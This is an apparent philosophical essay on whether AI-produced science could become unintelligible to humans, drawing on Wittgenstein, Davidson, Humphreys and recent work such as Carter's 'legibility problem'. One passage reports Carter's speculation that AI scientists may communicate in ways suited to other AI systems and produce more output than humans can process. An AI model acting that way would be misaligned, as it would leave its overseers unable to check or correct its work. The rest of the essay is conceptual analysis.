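# Whether a machine's scientific language could be unintelligible to humans

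## What it would mean for a machine's science to be unintelligible

A machine's science would be unintelligible if an artificial intelligence (AI) system did science in a language, or by a kind of reasoning, that people could not understand. There are two separate worries here. The first is that the science might be too large or too difficult for a human mind. The second comes from the philosophy of language. If words get their meaning from activities and reactions that speakers share, then a machine that shares none of our life might produce sentences, even short and simple ones, that we could not understand however clever we were. Ludwig Wittgenstein had this view of meaning in mind when he wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it.

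### From hybrid to automated science

Philosophers of science asked a version of this question before today's AI systems existed. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which people do science partly with machines, from an automated one, in which machines do all of it. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting but confined his paper to the hybrid one, which he expected for the near term. Even in the hybrid scenario, he saw what he called the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

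To make part of the difficulty precise, he called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowing its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Most computer simulations are essentially opaque to us because the computation is too fast and too complex for any person or group to retrace.

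Much of hybrid science is still intelligible to humans, because people design its representations to suit both the computer and the human user. A forecaster who could never retrace a weather simulation still gets a map of wind and rain, whereas in the automated scenario nobody needs the map. Humphreys touched on this harder case only in a footnote, where he allowed that there could be non-human conceptual categories and asked how far humans could understand them. In his later work, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reads it, he described hybrid science as "translating" the relevant parts of a computation into the "grammar" of a human perspective, and took machine learning to be the main case where the translation fails.

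Some philosophers doubt that machines are displacing people from science. Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, reply to Humphreys that displacement comes in degrees, and that scientists cannot leave it to machine-learning models to create those models, test them and interpret their outputs. This seems right about present practice in fields such as neuroscience, but it is less secure as a claim about what must remain human. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point to the large set of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with computer-checkable proofs, and argue that machines can now do almost all the work of investigation in fields such as mathematics.

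Chiang (2000) is an early fictional version of the automated scenario. The one-page story, published in *Nature*, takes the form of an editorial from a scientific journal that has received no report of original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people with altered brains, now do the research and share it through a medium called digital neural transfer. Human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. The remaining human scientists try to interpret metahuman science by deciphering its publications, taking its devices apart to learn how they work, and observing its laboratories from a distance. Adults cannot become metahumans, because the gene therapy works only on an embryo whose nervous system has not begun to form. But the interpreters have made some progress, and experiments have confirmed one decipherment of some ten-year-old papers on genetics.

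In *More-than-human science*, a 2025 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, the philosopher Brandon Boesch treats the automated scenario as one more step in a long history of instruments, from microscopes and thermometers to the computers that took over most of the calculations for American space flight from mathematicians such as Katherine Johnson. He suggests that machines might pursue questions that human scientists have no motive to ask, and that they might come to know things our brains cannot take in. These are separate sources of strangeness, because an answer that people can understand may still baffle them if they do not see why anyone would want it.

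The computational biologist Matthew Carter gave the problem its most recent name in *The Legibility Problem* (2026). The term refers to the risk that scientific knowledge from AI systems becomes incompatible with human understanding. Carter distinguishes this problem, which concerns what the systems produce, from interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside them. He argues that AI scientists will have no intrinsic reason to keep to human categories. They may use concepts that do not map onto ours, communicate in ways that suit other AI systems, and bury their discoveries in more output than any human institution can process. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives some reason to expect the last of these, arguing that scientific papers are as long as they are because people must read them, that disciplines exist because no person can master all of science,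 and that neither limit applies to a machine.

One could also reject the question. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) quotes Chiang's story and answers that science is the art of explaining nature to humans, so "there is no science beyond our language". This is harmless as a proposal about the word "science", but it doesn't change the situation. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly, with a vaccine, say, or the structure of a protein, but never explains why the answer is right. People would still have to decide how to live with its output, whatever they called it. Heidari and Mohseni would call the oracle's answers *verified* findings once they had been checked, and reserve *understood* for verified findings that members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest. We can then ask whether some verified findings could never become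 understood ones, without having to decide what counts as science.

### Four senses of "unintelligible"

Carter uses "legibility" for several problems that need different solutions. For example, extra readers could help when there are too many papers to read, where a dictionary wouldn't, but they couldn't supply a missing concept. Four narrower terms distinguish these problems.

A language or term is **untranslatable** if nobody can express it in words that a human language already has, though the language may later gain such words. This is a different difficulty from long sentences or an unreadable script. Carter follows Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, in holding that quantum mechanics introduced a framework "incommensurable" with the older physics, which means roughly that the central terms of one do not translate into the other without loss. If that is correct, a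 physicist of 1890 could not have expressed the term "quantum state", even by paraphrase. Yet students learn it every year by working problems, without translating it into the older vocabulary.

**Unlearnable** is a stronger word. It applies to a language or concept that no human could learn to use correctly, whatever the training. Real examples are hard to find because anyone who could demonstrate such a concept by using it would have learned it. The nearest human case is a concept that one person cannot learn to use but others can. A man born unable to tell red from green will never pick out ripe tomatoes by their colour, however much training he gets. Yet the word "red" is easy to translate (German *rot*), he can read it on a page, and applying it takes no long chain of reasoning. Chiang's adults are in the same position with digital neural transfer.

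For the species as a whole, it is harder for a term to be unintelligible in one sense but not the other, since somebody can normally use a term that has an equivalent in some human language. But a term could have an exact definition in familiar words that nobody could apply because it ran to ten million clauses. The definition of unintelligibility also leaves open whether correct use may depend on an instrument. If the man in the tomato example had an instrument that measured the light from each tomato, he would sort them perfectly, but it would be unclear whether he had learned to use "red" correctly.

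Reasoning is **unsurveyable** if a person can follow each step but the whole is too long or complex to take in. The standard human example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check more cases than any person could survey. Heidari and Mohseni note that people had designed the overall strategy and could understand the program. Each case uses only words that mathematicians already have and ideas that they could learn. Humphreys's essential opacity is mostly of this sort. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, suggests that machines might produce more unsurveyable reasoning because AI models, unlike human theories, don't have to be compressed enough for us to run them in our heads.

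Finally, text or signals are **illegible** if present readers cannot make them out. No one could read Linear B, the script on Bronze Age clay tablets from Crete and mainland Greece, until 1952. Then Michael Ventris showed that the language was an early form of Greek, and many tablets turned out to be palace accounts of goods such as sheep and oil. A modern reader could translate, learn and follow everything in them. Illegibility describes only what readers can make out at a certain date. It may be caused by a missing concept, a lost key or bad handwriting, and these can look exactly alike to someone who cannot read the text.

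Plain ignorance falls under none of the four. People have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, and, as Carter notes, its mechanism is still not fully known. Pharmacologists are missing a fact about the body, but every sentence they write about the drug is intelligible.

### The words, the reasoning and the speaker

It also matters whether people fail to understand a machine's words or its reasoning. Any club player can read "knight to f5" when a chess engine, a program that recommends moves, suggests it, but the reasoning behind the move is often hard to understand. Carter reports that the top engines play in ways too far beyond human chess for people to understand fully, and players trust the moves because the engines win.

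A machine might also be puzzling as a speaker. Someone could understand every sentence of its research report, and follow the derivation too, without knowing whether the machine was asserting anything. This problem doesn't arise for chess engines, because the rules of the game fix what a move is and what it is for. Readers take the sentences of a report as assertions, and an assertion normally comes from someone who can be wrong and who will answer for it. Heidari and Mohseni observe that present AI systems do not answer to professional norms and stake no reputation on their claims. They raise the point in order to decide who should direct research, but it also bears on what a machine's report means.

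Arguments from complexity mainly concern the machine's reasoning. The argument from a shared way of living first concerns the speaker, and it applies to the words only if a word's meaning depends on who is using it and in what activity. Evidence about the reasoning, the speaker or the words therefore cannot simply be applied to the others. If researchers cannot interpret the inside of a network, it does not follow that its published sentences are meaningless to us.

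### Networks, language models and what they learn from

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns any negative sum into zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1, the sum is 4, and the unit passes 4 to the next layer. A training algorithm sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Styger and colleagues contrast this with the older "symbolic" AI, for which people wrote the symbols and rules themselves. Nothing requires a neural network's numerical operations to match steps of reasoning that a person could interpret.

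A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a test, such as checking that code runs correctly.

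A network's activations are the numbers its units compute while it processes an input, such as the 4 in the small example above. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. At each layer, a large language model typically represents each token as a list of thousands of activations. People can't tell what such a list represents just by looking at it, so interpretability researchers try to work it out.

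A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked how many hydrogen atoms are in three molecules of ethanol may first write that one molecule has six, then that three times six is eighteen. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so this text can help the model reach the answer. It is also far easier to read than the model's activations. But nothing guarantees that it records everything the activations contributed, so it may not be the whole of the reasoning.

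Today's language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so they start with our vocabulary and categories. *Cracking the AI Mirror* (2026), a blog summary of work on machine-generated research ideas, compares them to an expensive mirror because their suggestions tend to be variations on what researchers are already doing. Some game-playing systems learn without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules of chess and, by playing against itself, became stronger than any earlier player in under four hours, according to Carter. Any categories it uses to judge a position therefore did not come from human books about chess. But AlphaZero could not change how the pieces move, whereas a science can change its basic concepts. A language model that is trained further by reward falls between these cases. It starts with human words, but a reward for correct results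 does not by itself require it to keep using them as we do.

### The machine chemist and the term "K"

Suppose a machine runs a chemical laboratory and publishes its results in English. The reports are clear except for one term, "K". The machine reports whether each new material is K, and uses this to predict whether the material will survive repeated heating, which metals it will bond to, and how it will fail in damp air. Human chemists check the predictions for years and find them correct, but they have no word for what the K materials have in common. Some glasses, two alloys and a polymer are K, while close relatives of each are not.

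The lack of a matching word does not show that "K" is untranslatable, since a phrase may translate it. The chemists propose phrases in terms of density, bonding and structure, and each one fails on some new sample. But no number of failures shows that "K" is untranslatable, because the next phrase might succeed.

"K" may be unlearnable. The chemists could test this by training students on ten thousand labelled samples and correcting every wrong guess. Students who reached the machine's accuracy would have learned the term, even if they could not explain how they recognised K. If the students failed, the cause might only be poor teaching. If the chemists built a handheld detector that ran a copy of the machine's network, anyone could use it to sort materials into K and not-K, as the colour-blind man can sort tomatoes with his instrument.

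A machine's science could also be unintelligible because its terms combine too many properties. "K" might stand for a weighted sum of forty thousand measurable properties, all of them in the textbooks. Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* suggests that materials science and biology may contain patterns like this, which are stable and useful but too complex for a human to hold in mind. The post predicts that AI would find and apply them but probably couldn't communicate them to us, just as a dog will never understand quantum mechanics. Complexity alone doesn't justify that comparison, because a chemist could understand any one of the forty thousand terms and would fail only to grasp the total, while a dog can't follow even one step of quantum mechanics.

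"K" may also be merely illegible. The machine may have taken the letter from a column heading in an old data file, where it stood for a property that specialists in another field know by a different name and that no chemist has thought to check. In that case, chemists could learn what "K" means from a good index.

When the machine labels a sample "K", it may be describing the sample, recommending it for a use, or only producing a mark that its training rewarded. The chemists would have the same correct predictions in each case, so they cannot tell from the predictions alone which it is doing.

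## Wittgenstein's lion and the idea of a form of life

The chemists could not tell from the machine's predictions whether "K" was a description, a recommendation or an empty mark. Wittgenstein (1953) made a similar point in *Philosophical Investigations* with a pile of building stones. One man says "Five slabs" to report how many are in the pile, and another says "Five slabs!" to order someone to bring him five. Wittgenstein adds that even the tone of voice could be the same. The difference lies in the part the words play in what people are doing. Someone who hears the order fetches the stones, while someone who hears the report may only write down a number.

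### Language-games

The *Investigations* opens with a passage in which Augustine recalls learning to talk by noticing which sound his elders made as they moved towards each thing. Wittgenstein finds in it a picture of language in which every word stands for an object, and he describes a language for which that picture would be correct. A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and his assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. We can imagine these four words as the whole language of a tribe. Wittgenstein calls this a language-game, a term he also applies to any use of words together with the activity it belongs to.

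Even the builder's assistant has to learn more than which sound goes with which shape. Pointing at a slab and saying "slab" could teach him to fetch the stone, count it or keep away from it, depending on the training that follows. Wittgenstein compares this to a brake lever, which is a lever only as part of the whole mechanism and on its own could be anything or nothing. He makes the same point with chess, where telling a beginner "This is the king" shows him how to use the piece only if he already knows the rules, or has at least seen enough games to know what a piece is.

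Wittgenstein's examples of language-games include scientific activities, such as forming and testing a hypothesis and presenting the results of an experiment in tables and diagrams, alongside giving orders, telling jokes and praying. The list is open, because people invent new language-games and forget old ones. He compares our language to an old city with a maze of little streets and new suburbs with straight ones. The suburbs include the symbolism of chemistry and the notation of the calculus.

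Wittgenstein writes that if a pupil lacks the concepts, he will teach the pupil to use the words by examples and by practice, and that in doing so he will communicate no less than he knows himself. On this account, people can learn a term that can't be translated. A newcomer to chemistry, for example, doesn't need a translation of its symbols into older words.

### Agreement in form of life

"Form of life" is Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities and reactions in which words have their use. He never defines it, and Hacker, one of his later translators, counts only three occurrences in the *Investigations* proper. In the first, Wittgenstein writes that to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life. In the second, he calls speaking a language part of an activity, or of a form of life. In the third, an imagined critic asks whether human agreement decides what is true and false.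 Wittgenstein replies that it is what people *say* that is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. This is agreement "in form of life", not in opinions.

If two people measure a table and one says it is 80 centimetres long while the other says 90, they disagree in their opinions. They can settle the matter because they agree on much else. Both put the end of the tape at one edge of the table, read off the number at the other edge, and expect the same number if they try again. Wittgenstein adds that a language needs agreement in judgements as well as in definitions, and that what we call "measuring" depends partly on a certain constancy in the results. If everyone got a different length every time they measured a table, it would make little sense to ask who had measured correctly.

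Wittgenstein thinks that nothing deeper justifies this agreement. A teacher can give reasons for continuing a series of numbers in one way and not another, but the reasons soon run out, and then the teacher simply goes on. To show what is missing when others cannot go on in the same way, Wittgenstein describes a man who moves one point of a pair of compasses along a given line while the other point draws a second line. The man keeps opening and closing the compasses, apparently with great precision, and looks at the first line as if it determined what he did. Onlookers find no regularity in this and cannot learn to do it. Wittgenstein suggests that we would perhaps say the line seems to intimate to the man which way to go, but that it is not a rule.

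The machine chemist is like this man in that nobody can learn from its labels how to label the next sample. But its labels, unlike anything the man does with his compasses, lead to predictions that other people can check, and these give the chemists a reason to think that it is responding to something in the samples.

Commentators disagree about whether a form of life is mainly biological or mainly cultural. Sunday Grève (2023), in *Artificial Forms of Life*, avoids the choice by reading it as a pattern of activity, which may be small, such as pointing to the shape of a blue vase, or large, such as the whole of human life. Whether someone pointed to the vase's shape or its colour depends on what happened before and after, since no special movement or feeling distinguishes the two. On this reading, the question about machines is which patterns of activity they could share with us.

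### The lion and the traveller

The remark about the lion comes from later material, which the first editors of the *Philosophical Investigations* printed as its second part. Peter Hacker and Joachim Schulte, who edited the fourth edition (2009), separated this material from the book and called it "Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment". They warn that it was work in progress and that Wittgenstein would probably have moved and redrafted many of the remarks. Their current order is therefore useful but inconclusive evidence of what he meant.

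A few lines before his remark about the lion, Wittgenstein responds to the claim that what is internal is hidden from us. If he sees someone writhing in pain with an evident cause, he does not think that the person's feelings are hidden from him. We also call some people transparent. But one human being can be a complete enigma to another, as we learn when we come to a strange country with entirely strange traditions. We may master the country's language and still not understand its people, though not because we don't know what they are saying to themselves. "We can't find our feet with them," he writes. Immediately before the remark about the lion, he describes "I can't know what is going on in him" as above all a picture, which expresses a conviction without giving reasons for it.

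The traveller in this passage can translate every sentence he hears. Suppose his hosts fall silent whenever he praises one of their children, and laugh when he thanks them for a meal. He asks what they were thinking, and they tell him truthfully, but he still doesn't understand them because he doesn't know what role praise and thanks play in their lives.

In context, the lion is a more extreme version of the traveller's hosts. We are to imagine that it talks and that a dictionary would not be enough for us to understand it. The remark is therefore about understanding a speaker, and Wittgenstein denies that what we are missing is hidden inside the speaker. If he is right, even a complete reading of a machine's internal states would not by itself make the machine intelligible *as a speaker*, though it might help us understand its words.

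### What keeps us from understanding the lion

Readers who meet Wittgenstein's remark about the lion on its own often take it as a claim about animals. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, quotes a critic who objects that lions do communicate, and that Wittgenstein might have agreed if he had gone and watched some. This critic assumes Wittgenstein thought the lion's consciousness was too alien for us to understand.

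Some Wittgenstein scholars hold a more careful version of the species reading. According to Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, any form of life open to lions is so far from ours that no noise a lion made would count as speech. Hans-Johann Glock similarly thinks that we need shared perceptual capacities, needs and emotions to understand an alien language, and that we presumably couldn't understand spherical Martians. These are serious claims about language, but they fit Wittgenstein's remark badly because it begins by supposing that the lion does talk.

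In "If a Lion Could Talk" (1994), Steven Burns connects the lion with Wittgenstein's long attack on the idea that meaning is a private inner state. Burns argues that we recognise meaning and understanding by public criteria, so we would not understand a talking lion just because it told us what goes on inside it. A trained listener, for example, can tell from fine differences in the playing whether a musician has mastered a phrase or is merely imitating it, without inspecting the musician's mental state.

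Wittgenstein makes a similar point about dogs. A dog can expect its master, but however clever it is, it cannot expect him the day after tomorrow, because that kind of expectation is part of a life with calendars and appointments.

Burns doesn't think the barrier is permanent. The practices and agreements we would need to share with the lion "would take years to build up", but he gives no reason to think they are impossible. He learned this approach from his teacher Peter Winch, who worked out a human case in 1964 in reply to Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre had discussed a people who believed that each person's soul was in a piece of wood he carried with him. Anyone who lost the wood anointed himself as though for burial. MacIntyre understood the words but found the belief incoherent. In Burns's retelling, Winch looked for something comparable in MacIntyre's own life and found it in an engagement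 ring that is also a family heirloom. A man who carelessly loses such a ring may feel remorse and make gestures of mortification, and nobody thinks this irrational.

Winch's method depends on finding such a comparison. People and lions both need food and shelter, protect their young and enjoy the warmth of the sun, so an interpreter would have somewhere to start. A machine that never eats and has no young offers fewer comparisons of this kind, but it may offer others if it weighs samples and repeats experiments.

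Another reading distinguishes understanding what a person says from understanding the person. *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats* (Sandis, 2015) takes its title from a letter that Wittgenstein wrote to the economist Piero Sraffa in 1949. Wittgenstein had come to believe that some people can hardly make themselves understood to each other, and that we overlook this because people look so alike. He and Sraffa understood each other's words perfectly well, but "the differences of their whole lives" divided them. Sandis therefore calls the barrier biographical rather than metaphysical or biological.

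Sandis gives an example from the television series *Futurama*. Two aliens watch an episode of *Friends* and laugh at all the jokes. Then one of them asks why Ross, the largest friend, does not simply eat the other five. The aliens know enough English to get the jokes, but they fail to understand something about the characters that every human viewer understands.

Sandis also quotes a late manuscript in which Wittgenstein considers a man whose anger we cannot explain. After some experience we might know how the man will react, "but still not be able to follow him". We can therefore have prediction without understanding with speakers as well as with theories.

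The readings of Burns and Sandis fit the remark best, because they explain why it comes just after the example of a traveller who already knows the language. On these readings, the lion gives little support to the claim that a machine's scientific *words* would be unintelligible to us. Arguing for that claim requires Wittgenstein's more general account of how words depend on what people do with them. An example from his writings on mathematics is closer to science than the lion is.

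### People who sell wood by area

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, which editors selected from his manuscripts and published in 1956, Wittgenstein imagines people who stack wood in piles of any height and charge by the area of ground each pile covers. A knee-high pile that covers four square metres costs twice as much as a shoulder-high pile that covers two, although the second may contain more wood by our reckoning. The sellers justify this by saying that, of course, anyone who buys more wood must pay more.

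A visitor could try to correct them by taking a pile they call small and spreading out the logs until they cover more ground. This might convince the sellers, but they might also reply that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. In that case, Wittgenstein writes, we would presumably say that they do not mean the same as we do by "a lot of wood", and that they have a quite different system of payment.

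Whether the wood sellers are calculating wrongly depends on what they are trying to do. They measure two sides and multiply, and their arithmetic is correct. If they want the price to match how long the wood will burn, they are making a mistake, and they will find out next winter. If the price has no such purpose, it is hard to say what their mistake is. In the same passage, Wittgenstein asks why people should not charge every buyer the same price however much wood he takes, or give the wood away. These customs would be unusual, but nobody would call them errors in calculation.

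The rest of the sellers' lives is hard to fill in. Barry Stroud pointed out in a 1965 article that a man could pick up as much of their wood as he could possibly lift, drop it, and find from the way it fell that he had lifted more than he could possibly lift. If "more wood" has no connection with carrying, building or burning, we start to lose our reason for thinking the phrase is about quantity. If it has the usual connections, the sellers should eventually notice something odd about their prices.

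In either case, their language is easier for us to understand than their behaviour. The pricing rule can be stated in one English sentence, and a visitor could trade at their market the next morning, but he would not see the point of pricing wood that way. His position is close to the traveller's, and the wood-sellers are not an example of people whose language others cannot translate or learn.

A machine might behave similarly in science. Suppose the machine chemist calls one of two theories "better confirmed", and human chemists discover that it always favours the theory with data from more instruments, whatever the data showed. They could use this rule to predict every ranking. To find out whether the machine was making a mistake or doing something other than confirming theories, they would have to watch what it did next. If it kept relying on the "better confirmed" theory to design experiments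 despite repeated failures, they would have little reason to translate its phrase as "better confirmed". If it revised its rankings after failures, they could start to see the ranking as a clumsy attempt at something they do themselves.

### The argument for machines

Wittgenstein never argued that a machine could have a language closed to people. But his account of meaning suggests an argument for it:

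1. What a sentence means depends on the practice in which speakers use it.
2. A person can understand the sentence only by sharing that practice or being able to join it.
3. A machine could use sentences in a practice that no human being could join.
4. So a machine could have a language that no human being could understand.

"Five slabs" can be a report or an order, and only the activity it is part of distinguishes the two, which supports premise 1. But Wittgenstein identified the meaning of a word with its use only for "a large class of cases".

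One objection is that the world also helps determine what scientific words mean. As Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s, people who spoke of "water" in 1750 were talking about H₂O, although nothing they did with the word involved hydrogen. By the same reasoning, "K" might refer to a real property of materials whether or not anyone shares the machine's way of using it. This is plausible, but it doesn't help the chemists much. They could already say that "K" refers to whatever the machine is detecting, but they want to know how to use the term.

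Wittgenstein's remark about an explorer in an unknown country supports Premise 2. Sandis quotes Wittgenstein's statement that shared human behaviour is the system of reference by which we interpret an unknown language. The explorer decides that certain sounds are orders because of what people do before and after them. An explorer who could make no sense of what the people did could not begin to interpret their language. In *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, Sandis applies a similar idea to the hope that language models will translate animal sounds. He writes that sharing a concept means sharing a form of life and its everyday practices, so animals may have concepts that we lack.

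The premise is too strong if it covers every degree of understanding. In the same essay Sandis grants that dogs have a working understanding of phrases such as "where's your ball?", although no dog could join in most of what we do with words. People can also understand practices from outside. A physicist deaf from birth may know more about musical pitch than any violinist. She can calculate which strings will sound out of tune and explain why, though she can't tune one by ear. She still understands the word "pitch", even if she misses something about it.

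Wittgenstein also imagines people who speak only to themselves, as they go about their work. An explorer who watched and listened to them might succeed in translating their language and could then predict what they would do. He would not need to join them, though as a human being he presumably could.

Sandis also argues that it would be bizarre if nobody could even begin to understand another person without already sharing a form of life in a strong cultural sense, because people come to share a life partly by trying to understand each other. He concludes that there must be "points of entrance". A weaker version of premise 2, that a person who cannot join a practice cannot *fully* understand its language, survives these objections. With this version, the argument shows only that a machine could have a language that people could not fully understand. The gap in understanding might be anywhere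 from slight, like the physicist's, to very large, like the dog's.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Its best support comes from Wittgenstein's point about agreement in judgements. Suppose a thousand copies of the machine chemist's network agree on how to label every new sample, and no trained human can match their labels. The copies seem to have the kind of agreement that our own measuring depends on, and we seem unable to share it.

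But copies of one machine would agree whatever they had learned. Wittgenstein makes fun of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its reports are true. The case would be stronger if machines of different designs, trained on different samples, came to agree about K, corrected one another's mistakes, and applied the term in the same way to materials new to all of them. People could watch all this and still need an instrument to take part.

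The obvious reply is that machines that do science already share our practice of measuring, predicting and intervening. The machine chemist tests hypotheses and presents experimental results, and both activities are on Wittgenstein's list of language-games. If it reports that a film is 4.2 millimetres thick, a human chemist can check with a gauge. If it predicts that a K material will crack in damp air, she can leave a piece out and see. These are points of entrance in Sandis's sense, and a talking lion would not offer them. They also give an interpreter some of what Winch needed, an activity of our own to compare with the strange one.

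The reply shows that a machine which succeeds at science *by our tests* cannot have a practice wholly closed to us, but not that every part of the practice is open. The chemists and the machine share the measurements at the start and the cracked samples at the end, but in between the machine uses "K" in a way the chemists can't reproduce. The handheld detector would allow them to take part in the sorting, but not to correct its results or to say how "K" should apply to a new kind of material. There is no definite answer to whether they would then have joined the practice.

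The reply would not apply to a machine whose aims puzzled us as much as the wood-sellers' prices and whose results we could not test. But we would have much less reason to say that such a machine was doing science. We might also have less reason to say that it had a language, since Donald Davidson argued that we could have no evidence of a language we could not interpret.

### Whether language models share human practices

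Today's language models are an odd case for the argument, because their vocabulary comes from us. A model trained on human text uses "melting point" much as chemists do. It can define the term, apply it in a calculation and correct a student who confuses it with boiling point. If meaning is use, the model seems to have learned what the term means.

In *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that a language model has not joined the practice at all. He describes a conversation between a person and a model as a new type of language-game in which only the person does the normative work, such as judging whether an answer is right. He gives three conditions for this asymmetry: only the human receiver enforces standards of correctness, only humans are accountable for the consequences, and the model's output has standing only if people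 take it up.

Suppose a model writes that a compound melts at 80 °C, and a chemist who relies on the figure finds that the compound melts at 95 °C. She can call the output wrong, but on Fenoglio's account the model has broken no commitment, because it never made one. If she had published the figure, she would be the one who had to withdraw it.

Fenoglio draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge, and that understanding an assertion means keeping track of what follows from it. Fenoglio argues that the asymmetry does not shrink as models improve, and that more fluent models only make it easier for people to forget. He also holds that no evidence from behaviour could show that a model had joined the practice, because joining requires a position among others who can challenge and sanction you, and in which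 you bear the consequences. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

Fenoglio thinks the lion remark applies even more strongly to language models than to lions. This is plausible when applied to the speaker, since a lion feels hunger and pain, while a language model, if Fenoglio is right, has no stake in the conversation. But the remark applies less to a model's words than to a lion's. The lion's words would come from a life we don't share, while the model's sentences come from ours, and Fenoglio accepts that people can interpret and use them within human practices. A chemist who reads "this compound melts at 80 °C" knows what the sentence means and how to check it, whatever she thinks of its source.

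His view therefore does little to support the fear of an unintelligible machine language. If an output that no person reads has no standing, then a report that one machine writes for another is not yet a move in any language-game, and it contains no meaning for people to miss. Premise 3 then fails because the machine has no practice of its own. Fenoglio similarly regards the conventions that researchers have seen emerge among interacting models as stable patterns that become norms only through human oversight.

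This is hard to accept in every possible case. If many machines ran laboratories for years, challenged one another's reports, and refused to rely on any machine whose results the others could not repeat, they would be doing much of what Brandom describes. Anyone who held that they still had no practice until a person read the reports would need to explain what the reader added. Fenoglio could reply that the machines have nothing to lose, but a machine that can no longer get its experiments run has arguably lost something.

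Critics of language models often find fault with the machine itself. Yann LeCun, for example, holds that the models lack grounding and interaction with the physical world, and he wants systems that build internal models of it. Fenoglio replies that a richer internal model is only a more elaborate artefact for people to interpret. Wittgenstein's examples suggest focusing instead on what people do with words. The shopkeeper in the *Investigations* who receives a slip marked "five red apples" opens a drawer, compares a colour sample and counts out the fruit. A system that only produces text about apples does none of this. Connecting it to a laboratory's balances and furnaces would bring it closer to the shopkeeper, even if its internal picture of the world stayed the same.

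Sunday Grève argues instead that machines could share the human form of life completely. He is answering critics such as Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that the human form of life could not be programmed, and Thomas Fuchs, who argues that robots can never share it because they are not alive. Sunday Grève asks us to imagine that humanoid robots had always lived among people in roughly equal numbers, and that nobody had noticed a difference for thousands of years. Words such as "intelligent" and "conscious" would have developed to describe both groups. If someone then opened a few heads and found no brains in some of them, neither group would have a good reason to conclude that the other had never really been conscious. He argues that our own words developed in the same way, since people used them for a very long time while knowing almost nothing about brains.

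The argument is persuasive about brains, but its conditions are extreme. The robots would have to sweat, sleep, get drunk and go through puberty, and their memories and processing speeds would have to be as limited as ours, which rules out a machine that can consider forty thousand properties at once. Sunday Grève accepts that a superhuman robot would seem to fall short of these conditions, and says he intended this. A machine that met them would do science at about our pace and in our way, and its papers would be no harder to read than a colleague's.

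He also holds that no known animal shares any part of the human form of life, because each part depends on its place in the whole. A dog's fear is therefore not a lesser version of human fear. We call it "fear" because it resembles ours, and the word has served us fairly well. Chemists could describe a superhuman machine as "measuring" and "testing" because of a similar resemblance, but they would have to study its work to find out how far the resemblance went.

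## Whether there can be a language no one could translate

Chemists who study a machine's work can find out what its reports mean only if the reports are in a language. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nothing could show us both that some activity is language and that we could never translate it. The paper is about cultures and scientific theories, but if its argument works, it applies to any speaker.

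Donald Davidson's "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" criticises the idea of a conceptual scheme, a system of concepts through which a speaker is said to organise experience. If two people have different schemes, one person's beliefs may have no counterpart in the other's. Davidson noticed that people who argue for such differences usually describe them in plain English. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi contains a metaphysics too alien to be "calibrated" with English, and then used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Kuhn described the science of earlier centuries in the vocabulary of a later one.

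To make the idea definite, Davidson ties schemes to languages. A French speaker and an English speaker can share a scheme because people can translate between French and English. A scheme therefore corresponds to a set of intertranslatable languages, and a scheme different from ours would belong to a language outside our set. The failure of translation could be total, meaning that we could translate no significant range of sentences, or partial.

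### The argument against total failure

The quickest argument that no language could be wholly untranslatable is that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is equally good evidence that it isn't speech. A chemist who cannot interpret the clicks of a cooling furnace, for example, doesn't conclude that the furnace has an alien language. Davidson accepted the conclusion but thought the argument too easy, because it simply makes translatability part of the definition of a language. He asked whether anything else could make something a language. If there were a test that did not mention translation, a language might pass it and still be untranslatable.

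He found two candidates in the writings of Whorf, Feyerabend and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. On the first, a language organises the world or experience, and on the second, it fits the world or experience.

A language can organise the world only if the world already contains many things, just as we organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it. Being told to organise the closet itself, and not the things inside, would bewilder us. We can say that another language organises things differently only if we can pick out the same things ourselves. An English speaker can notice that another language has a single word for shoes and hats because she can identify both. Differences like this make sense against a background of successful translation, but they give us no idea of a language that we couldn't translate at all. The same problem arises if we say that a language organises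 experience instead of the world. The parts of experience would be events such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, so a language that organised them would be very like our own. It would also need words for knives, railroads and mountains, which are not experiences.

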